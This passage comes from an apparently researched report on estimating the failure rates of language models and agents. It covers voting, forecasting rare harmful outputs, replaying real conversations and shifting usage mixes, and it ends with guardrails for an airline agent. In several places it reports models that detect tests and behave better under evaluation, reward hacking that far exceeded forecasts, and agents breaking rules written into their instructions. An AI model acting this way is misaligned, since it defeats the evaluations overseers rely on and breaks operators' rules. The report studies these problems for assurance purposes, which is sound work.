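Voting was much more reliable than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently at their observed rates, they would fail together on about 4.3% of the substances with several statements. Under the same assumption, voting would be more reliable than the best model only if that model failed on more than about 8% of those substances.

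This calculation is slightly pessimistic because it counts any two model failures as a system failure. The program votes on each hazard statement separately, so the system does not fail if two models omit different statements. But the part of the program that combines the answers can also fail. If it failed on 5% of demands, the envelope for voting would start at 8.3%, about the same as for Gemini alone. In the actual runs, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. The exception occurred when a server error removed Gemini's answer and the two remaining models had to agree.

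The 267 calls are weaker evidence than 267 independent demands would be, because ten runs on the same page are not independent of one another. All of Gemini's failures concerned one substance, and Qwen's concerned three. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, the envelope for GPT-5 mini widened to 0.4–33.5%, and the calculated envelope for voting widened to 4.8–40.7%. With so few substances, the study cannot establish whether voting or GPT-5 mini is more reliable.

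Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three attempts at each of 257 programming tasks. It solved 47.1% on the first attempt and 49.4% in at least one of three. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 85%. Repeating a task mostly shows whether the model can do that task and provides little evidence about other tasks.

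The two groups of substances would also be hard to use. Assessors can sort a substance into the right group only if they already know how many hazard statements it has, which is part of what the program is supposed to determine. To estimate a profile from a log of real requests, they would need to group substances by a feature they know beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

### Reliability for a particular user

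Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argues that a language model has no single reliability, because different people give it different tasks and require different things of it. He concludes that an assessor should make a claim about a specific group of users. His example is a customer-support service that answers questions about disputed bills. Each whole conversation counts as one demand. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice and revealing private account information. The company accepts the service only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure.

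Suppose the assessors estimate the rate at 1.8%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate meets the target but the bound does not, so the evidence is insufficient. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the assessors would need about 1,400 independent conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

Even a correct list of demands may not be detailed enough, because people can phrase the same request in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Assessors therefore need a second distribution, the share of users who phrase a demand in each way. Suppose the support service fails on 1% of refund questions that customers type as a short sentence and on 20% of those they paste in as a long email. It then fails on 2.9% of refund questions if a tenth are emails,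 and on 10.5% if half are. A test that used only short sentences would give an estimate of 1% in both cases.

Failures also differ in severity. An awkward phrase is less serious than a false statement that a dispute has been resolved, and a refusal to answer may or may not count as a failure. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that across several model families, models trained to follow instructions were correct more often but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human reviewers overlooked some of these errors, especially on difficult questions. A company that prefers a refusal to a wrong answer might therefore rank the models differently from one that counts only correct answers.

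The oracle is another source of error. For large tests, assessors often use another language model as the judge, and such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers like their own. Suppose the true rate of serious failures is 2%, and the judge detects 80% of them but also flags 3% of acceptable conversations. It will report

**0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0454,**

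or about 4.5%. Assessors who know both of the judge's error rates can work backwards to 2%. But if they know only that the false-alarm rate is between 2% and 4%, the same report fits any true failure rate from about 0.7% to 3.3%. The company could not tell whether the service met its 2.5% target, however many conversations it tested. To estimate the judge's error rates, experts have to check a sample of its decisions. Agreement between several judges is not enough, because they may share a bias.

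Zhao's last problem is dependence between turns of a conversation. If a model misunderstands the first message, its next nine answers may all be wrong. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

**effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),**

where *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number in each conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same conversation. With *ρ* at 0.5, 2,000 responses from 200 conversations are worth only about 364 independent ones. Treating each conversation as one demand avoids this problem, but conversations may still depend on one another if, for example, they concern the same billing error or use the same outdated policy document.

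Zhao proposes methods for each of these problems but says that nobody has yet tested them together. His figures for the support service are invented. He also leaves out AI agents, which take actions with tools. For an agent, one demand might be a whole mission, and assessors would have to judge the agent's intermediate actions and side effects as well as the result.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

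A provider may need to know about behaviour too rare to appear in any test of practical size. After 1,000 tests without a failure, assessors can claim with 95% confidence only that a model fails on fewer than 0.3% of prompts, which could still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each prompt in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

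A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal many times and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even for prompts that did not produce it in testing. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Their method assumes that −ln *p*, where *p* is the highest probability expected in a sample of prompts, shrinks by the same factor each time the sample grows tenfold.

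Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability *p* of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.001. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.006, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.02. In practice the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

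This forecast concerns the most dangerous prompt, not the average failure rate. One prompt in 100,000 with a 2% chance of eliciting a harmful answer adds almost nothing to the PFD. But somebody who found that prompt and sent it 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a harmful answer at least once.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance and tried them on two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct probability 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. Their method, which uses only the worst prompts in the sample,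 underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Developers can therefore use the method as a warning of growing risk, but not as a confidence bound.

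It also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, so it accounts for the size of the sample but not for errors in the profile. Attackers who adapt their prompts to a model's refusals would break this assumption. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, such as a sentence about making chlorine gas, because a computer can calculate this without generating many answers. A model could give the same information in other words.

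### Replaying real conversations

A provider whose earlier model is already in use can take its test prompts from actual conversations. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in these steps:

1. They draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, together with the earlier part of each conversation.
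2. They remove the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model, acting as the oracle, counts how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs.
5. After the release, they repeat the count on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The last step, checking the forecast against actual use, is unusual. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before looking at the post-release results, but they updated their software in between.

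One study compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For prohibited content, the only misbehaviour the usual tests measure, there were 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the usual tests did so in seven (54%). Across all kinds of misbehaviour, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least that size.

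The forecast rates for three releases also correlated strongly with the actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones, even if it predicts changes poorly. The researchers had therefore planned a harder comparison, with a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no more accurate overall. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It thus seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which developers cannot know in advance.

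The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, they also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in service, so any remaining difference had to come from the test equipment or from chance. Most of the largest errors appeared in this comparison too. If the equipment had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Likely causes include tools that behaved differently in the replay. More test cases would not correct such differences, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about simulators.

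Replay also changes only one reply at a time. The user's earlier messages were responses to the old model, and nobody knows how the user would have replied to the new one. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The sample omits business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data. The measured rates may therefore be wrong for a bank that builds its own service on the same model.

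Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private records, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations volunteered by users. It replayed about 100,000 of them with five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues describe the forecasts as weaker but still informative. Volunteers may leave out sensitive conversations, and people's use of chatbots has changed since the WildChat conversations took place.

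## Whether general-purpose AI has a stable deployment distribution

Replaying last month's conversations predicts next month's failures only if people keep using the model in much the same way. Any other profile assumed for a language model has the same weakness. To test against a profile, assessors must list the system's uses and measure how often each occurs, and those frequencies must stay stable long enough for the results to remain valid. Records of how people use chatbots suggest that these conditions can roughly be met for broad categories of use. They are much harder to meet for the details that determine whether a model fails.

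### Listing the uses

Like most software, a language model accepts far too many different inputs to list, so assessors group messages into kinds of task.

Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. For the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, Anthropic found over 3,000 of these tasks in a million conversations from one week of November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). For the March edition, it sampled a week from February, and almost every task in the new sample had appeared in an earlier one (Anthropic, 2026). At this level of detail, the list of uses seems nearly complete.

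O*NET describes work that people already do, so a classifier that uses its task list has to put each new use under the closest existing task. If someone asks Claude to settle a conflict between two other AI agents, the classifier might record a manager resolving a dispute. The list can therefore look complete even when people use AI in ways it doesn't describe.

### Measuring how often each use occurs

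The largest study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers its consumer service from November 2022 to July 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had software classify the conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and computer programming only a small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, at a time when the service had 700 million weekly users.

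Anthropic's tool for the same job is Clio. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only the groups. With a million conversations, sampling error is very small. The most common task in November 2025, correcting errors in software, made up 6% of conversations, with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points.

Errors in classification matter more. The share of conversations in which users simply handed Claude a task rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025, then fell to 32% by November. Anthropic suggests new product features may explain the fall, but it had also switched to a newer model to classify conversations. It says such switches tend to have modest effects, so the fall is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

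The logs also leave out a lot:

- The ChatGPT study covers only the consumer product. Anthropic's business data cover only requests that reach the company directly, not those that come through another firm's cloud service. Models that people run on their own computers leave no central record at all.
- Business requests arrive without any link to earlier ones, so Anthropic can analyse only isolated exchanges. An assessor who wants to treat a whole conversation as one demand cannot reconstruct it from these data. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small requests, and each counts as a separate task.
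- Rare uses may not appear. A use that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of one million. If each of ChatGPT's 700 million users had one conversation a week, that use would still occur about 70 times a week.

A single profile for all users would also fit few of them. Software-related tasks make up 45.2% of Claude's use in India, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). In Uruguay, programming, analysis and systems work makes up 25.9%, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. The two figures may come from different editions of the data. Use varies by product too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' sessions with Claude but 48.1% of those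 in Claude Code.

### Whether the categories predict failure

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider OpenAI's usage data close in spirit to an operational profile. But a usage category is useful for assessing reliability only if the model fails about equally often throughout it.

The broad category of a request predicts failure to some extent. In Anthropic's November sample, Claude completed 78% of requests for help with everyday life and 61% of requests for software development. Success also fell as tasks got longer. These figures come from Claude's judgement of the transcripts. Anthropic checked those judgements against human ratings on a small set, and trusts them to show the direction of a difference but not its exact size.

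Yet success also varies among users doing the same task. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often, and about three points more often within the same narrow task. Experienced users may write better prompts, or people who got poor results may have left. Either way, an influx of beginners could raise the failure rate without changing the mix of tasks.

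Some categories are too broad to reveal much about the work. David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the top use among educators is "documenting/recording information", and that much the same categories lead in nearly every occupation. That category could include both staff meeting minutes and a patient's medication record, though errors in the two have very different consequences.

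### How quickly the mix changes

The two most recent samples of Claude's consumer service that use the same categories are three months apart.

| Share of conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 46% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal | 35% | 42% |
| Ten most common tasks together | 24% | 19% |

The total variation distance between the two profiles, measured over work, coursework and personal use, is 0.07. Anthropic attributes part of the change to winter holidays, when students had less coursework, and part to new and more casual users. The holiday effect should reverse, but the change in users may not, and two snapshots are not enough to separate the two effects.

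The June edition shows that a snapshot can miss large short-term changes in use. Anthropic (2026), which now samples conversations continuously, found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This is a distance of almost 0.15, twice the change over three months. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and had dropped sharply two days later.

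Regular swings like these need not invalidate a test. If a claim covers a whole year, an assessor can use a profile that covers a whole year, including its weekends and tax deadlines. A claim about the second week of April needs its own profile. Changes that do not repeat are more difficult to handle.

### New abilities and new versions

When a model becomes able to do something new, people start using it for that. The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that use had changed over eight months in which the models improved, Anthropic added features and the user base broadened. It is not known how much each of these contributed to the change. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the shares of two kinds of automated business use at least doubled. One was sales outreach, such as finding potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was monitoring financial markets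 and proposing trades.

Almost every task had appeared before, but a use that grows from a very small share can matter as much as a new one. If a use grows from 0.1% to 0.2% of demands and the model fails on a tenth of that use's demands, the added failures alone amount to 1 in 10,000 demands, which is all that a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows.

Updates raise a separate problem because they change both how the model responds and what people ask of it. Zhao defines the system under test as the model together with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its filters and the rules that route requests between models. He cites a 2023 study that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT released months apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about three months apart, so a profile recorded over a year would span several models.

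Frequent updates are less of a problem for a chatbot than for a control program with a single installation, because the chatbot's use produces evidence much faster. One with a million conversations a day handles 3,000 in about four minutes. Judging them takes far longer, but assessors can still get fresh evidence about each version quickly. However, this evidence comes from real users, who have already received any wrong answers.

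### Inputs chosen because they cause failure

In the PFD formula, how often a demand occurs and whether the system fails on it are separate inputs. Attackers make the first depend on the second by looking for demands on which the system fails and then sending those.

Suppose a model resists 99 of 100 known tricks for extracting dangerous instructions. A tester who picks tricks at random measures a failure rate of 1%. An attacker who finds the one that works can use it every time and tell others about it. If the developer blocks it, the attackers look for another. Zhao therefore calls for separate tests by simulated attackers and for worst-case reasoning.

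Such users exist. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a 154-page report by Anthropic on cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. A list of detected cases excludes those that went undetected, so it is not enough to determine what share of demands comes from attackers.

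How much attackers matter depends on the claim. If one conversation in 10,000 is hostile and half of those attacks succeed, they add 0.00005 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A company that promises correct answers in 95% of conversations can ignore that. But if the claim is that the model gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in a million, the attacks alone put the rate at 50 times the limit.

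### Inputs that agents create for themselves

An agent's next input often depends on what it has just done. If it deletes a file, its next step takes place on a computer without that file. Much of Claude's use is already agentic, and Anthropic reports that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out alone. In the chat products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or an article takes 13 exchanges with a person. In Claude Code, the person typically writes a single prompt, and Claude then produces or triggers most of what it reads next.

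A new version of an agent can therefore change its own profile, even if users ask for exactly the same things. Suppose a programming agent is always working on either sound code or broken code. At each step, the old version breaks sound code with a probability of 1% and repairs broken code with a probability of 19%. In the long run it spends 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, of its steps on broken code. The new version breaks code 2% of the time and repairs it 8% of the time, so it spends 20% of its steps there. If either version makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of steps with sound code and 2% of steps with broken code, the rates are:

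| Version | Steps on broken code | Serious mistakes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% | 0.195% |
| New | 20% | 0.48% |

A tester who ran the new version on a random sample of the old version's steps and counted only serious mistakes would measure a rate of 0.195% and see no difference between the versions, although the new version's true rate is about 2.5 times as high.

The remedy is to treat the whole job as one demand, as Zhao suggests for agents. The profile then covers only what comes from outside the agent, such as the user's request, the initial state of the computer, the tools and permissions available, and any human intervention. This makes each test longer and more expensive. Jobs also still aren't completely separate, because an agent may leave behind files or notes that affect the next one. For this reason, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say agents need a fundamentally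 different model from theirs.

### A world that adapts to the system

If enough people use a system, it changes the situations it later encounters. A teacher whose pupils use chatbots may set different homework, and a support chatbot may receive complaints that another chatbot wrote. Anthropic expects AI systems to interact with one another more often, perhaps in ways that people and simple classifiers cannot follow. It also calls the classification of Claude's work a moving target.

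Few measurements of this effect exist, and the clearest comes from Anthropic, where employees use Claude heavily. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the work of setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Much of that work exists only because the company uses AI. Anthropic is not a typical workplace, so these figures show how fast a profile can change under intensive use but don't measure how fast it is changing elsewhere.

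### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right mix of demands can mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. A model cannot respond in systematically different ways to two identical inputs, so it needs a clue, such as an invented company name or an inbox that contains only the five emails relevant to the test scenario. A profile of tasks would not record such clues, so a test could match real use on every feature in the profile and still contain them.

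Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of real cases, but recognises a share *s* of tests and behaves well in all of those. The tester will then observe a failure rate of

**(1 − s) × f.**

If the model recognises 90% of tests as tests, 30,000 tests without a failure support a bound of only 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. An oracle that missed 90% of failures would have the same effect. If the model recognises every test, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in use. The formula is also optimistic, because the scenarios most likely to make a model misbehave may be the most contrived and the easiest to recognise.

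In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave several models a mix of 1,000 test cases and real interactions and asked which were tests. Given one test and one real interaction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Research that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published with OpenAI the same year suggests that recognising a test changes how models behave. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments that altered this reasoning showed that such awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

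Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports that Apollo Research saw high levels of explicit evaluation awareness in an early version. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Explicit remarks give only a lower limit on evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

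More tests of the same kind do not help. Replaying real conversations removes some clues that it is a test, because real users wrote the messages, but an agent may still detect that its tools are simulated. Comparing misbehaviour rates before and after release can reveal a gap, if the misbehaviour is common enough to count and leaves traces the oracle can identify.

### What a rough profile can support

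Software had open-ended uses before chatbots. Google has long said that about 15% of each day's searches are new to it. Operating systems run programs that the systems' developers never imagined, yet Adams could measure how often faults appeared in IBM's products. In both cases, engineers can count failures in service without a complete list of inputs, and the result is informative as long as next month's use is broadly similar to this month's.

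The data on Claude suggest that a broadly similar mix of uses is enough to support modest claims. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of conversations about everyday life and 39% of those about software failed. If every category's failure rate lay within that range, a shift of 0.07 in the mix would change the overall rate by at most 0.07 × 0.17, or 1.2 percentage points. The larger swing between weekdays and weekends would change it by at most 2.6 points. A company that needed to know only whether more than half of conversations succeed could ignore both shifts. This assumes that the rates within each category stay the same, but the difference between new and experienced users shows that this is only roughly true.

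Assessors can also work without a single exact profile. Zhao suggests giving a range for each share that the data cannot pin down, dating the profile and naming the changes that would require a new one. Assessors would monitor the service more lightly between full tests. For example, the customer-support service failed on 1% of short refund questions and 20% of long emails. If the company expects emails to make up between 10% and 30% of these questions, the service's PFD across them is between 2.9% and 6.7%. The company can plan for the higher figure and retest if emails exceed 30%.

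Frequent retesting needs its own safeguards, because an unreliable service with a 5% chance of passing each weekly test has a 93% chance of passing at least once in a year. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for these repeated decisions.

With these precautions, a profile can support claims about fairly common failures that someone notices and the company can fix, such as wrong answers about a bill, unnecessary refusals or code that does not run. If the profile is somewhat wrong, the company will soon see it in the failure count.

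Rare catastrophic failures allow no such correction. They may come from uses too rare to appear in a sample of a million conversations, from attackers who look for them, or from a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Very small probabilities also matter because there are so many demands. With 700 million conversations a week, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen about every ten days. Use can also grow quickly. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of the company's own use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. If the number of demands grew in proportion, the PFD would have had to fall to less than a 250th of its earlier value to keep the expected number of failures the same.

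## Restricting general-purpose AI to a defined envelope

If assessors cannot find a stable profile for a general-purpose AI system, its developers may be able to impose one by limiting what people can use it for and which tools it has. For example, an airline might take a model that can write poems, programs and legal letters and use it only to manage bookings. The airline then has far fewer kinds of demand to test, provided it can enforce the limits.

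### An operational design domain without roads

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes giving every AI system an operational design domain (ODD). Heidy Khlaaf wrote it in 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits, and it reappeared as a preprint in June 2026, still with its original date. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model as such, because it has too many applications. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design of aircraft, not aircraft in general. Five categories replace the roads and weather of a vehicle's ODD:

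| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, finance, education |
| People involved | End users, people whose data the system uses, human reviewers |
| Vector, the part of the system where harm can arise | Sensors, training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race |
| Assets | Data, computing power, money, staff |

Assessors choose one application, work through combinations of the other categories and list the hazards they find. They grade each hazard's severity on a four-level scale and its frequency on a five-level scale, then combine the two grades into a risk index. For instance, a skin cancer classifier may mistake cancer for a harmless mark in patients with darker skin because its training data included too few of them. This hazard is graded 2B in Khlaaf's template, meaning critical in severity and probable in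 frequency. Developers then add safeguards and repeat the grading until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The frequency grade depends on the operational profile, and Khlaaf leaves the question of how to estimate it to other research. The grades are also coarse. In one example, a hazard is "occasional" if its probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

Many of the categories do not set limits that software can check. The park shuttle can measure rainfall, but no instrument can measure whether a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler belongs under law or productivity. Protected characteristics and assets identify who or what might be harmed, but not when the system should stop. The proposal is therefore more useful to assessors for finding hazards than for confining a system.

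### The model and its use

Safety engineers usually assess a system in the context where people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to the system's deployment context. Developers of the most capable AI models, however, mostly test the model itself, for example to see whether it can help someone build a weapon.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on the model "upstream" safety and work on its use "downstream" safety. They use a humanoid robot to show why the use matters. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

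Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know where it will go, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. They describe an electric motor that a car might have on each wheel, on the rear axle only, or in some other arrangement. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

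To join the two kinds of work, they suggest that upstream tests should identify general ways in which a model goes wrong, and that downstream engineers should work out what each would mean in a particular use. One existing method for this second step, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), uses a list of prompts. For an airline's support agent, the prompts might give:

| Prompt | Possible hazard |
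|---|---|
| Omission | The agent never submits a refund it has promised |
| Commission | It cancels a booking that nobody asked it to cancel |
| Too much | It refunds $500 instead of $50 |
| Other than | It changes another passenger's booking |

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) structure for the whole safety case. The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits and risks are fairly shared. Below it, engineers argue that the complete system is safe both inside its defined context and when it leaves that context. Separate arguments cover the AI models in the system, with one template for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

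This structure lets engineers trace a hazard in use back to the model. For example, an experimental system recommended drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden large change in the dose of one drug can be dangerous. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases, but the system recommended them in 35%. The developers added to its training a penalty for large dose changes and information about the previous dose, and its rate fell to 8%.

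They could do this because they trained the model themselves. An airline that rents access to another company's model usually cannot. In *What's Your Context*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) address engineers in this position, including those who build clinical assistants on closed-source models. They warn that the development of such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed around one context. They build on the BIG argument by setting out what these engineers should consider about the model and its use.

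### Hazards that follow the model everywhere

The opposing view is that some hazards come from the model itself, however it is used. Habli and colleagues accept this for abilities such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not do these things, then assess its safety once they know where it will operate.

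They are more reluctant to say the same about weapons. A model that explains how to make a pathogen causes harm only if someone has both the intention and the resources to use the explanation, so they see the risk as partly a property of society. That is a fair point about causes, but it is of little help to a company with millions of users, some of whom may have both. The company cannot choose its context as a factory can.

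An envelope also binds only the people who accept it. The airline's limits apply to the airline's agent, while other customers can use the same model for other purposes. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without any envelope. McDermid and colleagues compare such hazards to a jet engine that bursts and cuts an aircraft's power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Engineers analyse such an event separately because its effects spread far beyond the part that failed.

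The BIG argument therefore keeps a separate argument for the general-purpose model, adapted from a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues. Developers can argue that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, that controls would prevent such an outcome, that the model reliably behaves well, or that a credible AI adviser judges the model safe. An envelope supports only the argument from controls. McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of AI advisers, because an adviser with similar training data may share the model's weaknesses.

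### Limiting tools and inputs

The most direct way to enforce an envelope is to remove tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which may edit files, run commands and browse the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have tools only for a fixed range of tasks. Suppose the airline's agent has only four tools, for looking up, changing, cancelling and refunding bookings. No request can make it email a stranger or delete a file, because it has no tool for either.

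The airline can also limit what each tool can do. For instance, it can restrict the lookup tool to the bookings of the logged-in customer. An agent with a command line is much harder to restrict this way, since a single command can do almost anything on the computer.

Customers can still type anything, so the airline could add an input filter, typically another language model that rejects messages unrelated to its business. Suppose 10% of all messages are unrelated, and the filter lets through 5% of these and wrongly rejects 2% of proper requests. About 0.6% of the messages that reach the agent are then unrelated. If the airline tests only proper requests, it still cannot claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below about 0.006, because the agent might fail on every unrelated message.

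The 5% figure is also unreliable for hostile users, who can reword a message until the filter accepts it. If the filter and the agent use the same underlying model, the same trick may work on both.

### Rules that block actions

Hong and colleagues call such filters neural guardrails, because a trained model makes the decision and may get it wrong. A symbolic guardrail is a check written in ordinary code. In one airline benchmark, a set of standard test tasks, the agent must not cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. Hong and colleagues observed that agents could break this rule when it appeared only in their written instructions. A symbolic guardrail would enforce it as follows:

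1. The model asks the cancellation tool to cancel a booking.
2. Before the tool acts, the code checks the flight record.
3. If the customer has flown any part of the trip, the code refuses and gives the reason.
4. The model explains the rule to the customer or passes the case to a member of staff.

In the PFD formula, this sets *F(x)* to 0 for one type of failure on every demand *x*. The probability of that failure is then zero under every operational profile, so the airline does not need to know how often customers ask for such cancellations. This result depends on correct code and an accurate flight record.

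To find out how many rules developers could enforce this way, Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The few with checkable requirements all concerned domain-specific agents. They then examined three of these benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements. Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements, or about 70% of the total.

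When the enforceable rules appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the experiment. In the benchmark with the airline agent, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. Symbolic guardrails eliminated a large class of violations. Agents still completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because a clear refusal prompts them to try a permitted alternative.

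These results come from benchmark tasks rather than real customer service. The 74% is probably too high for agents in general, since most of the benchmarks had no rules precise enough to analyse. It also gives every requirement equal weight, so the other 26% could include the most important ones.

### What the support agent can still get wrong

Suppose the airline counts failures in 10,000 conversations, first with its rules only in the agent's instructions and then with symbolic guardrails. Later a storm grounds many flights, and far more customers ask about changes and compensation. The numbers are invented:

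| Failure | Instructions only | Guardrails | Guardrails, after storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels a partly flown trip | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds over $50 without approval | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels a trip the customer wanted to change | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Gives wrong information about compensation | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| **Total** | **170** | **120** | **460** |

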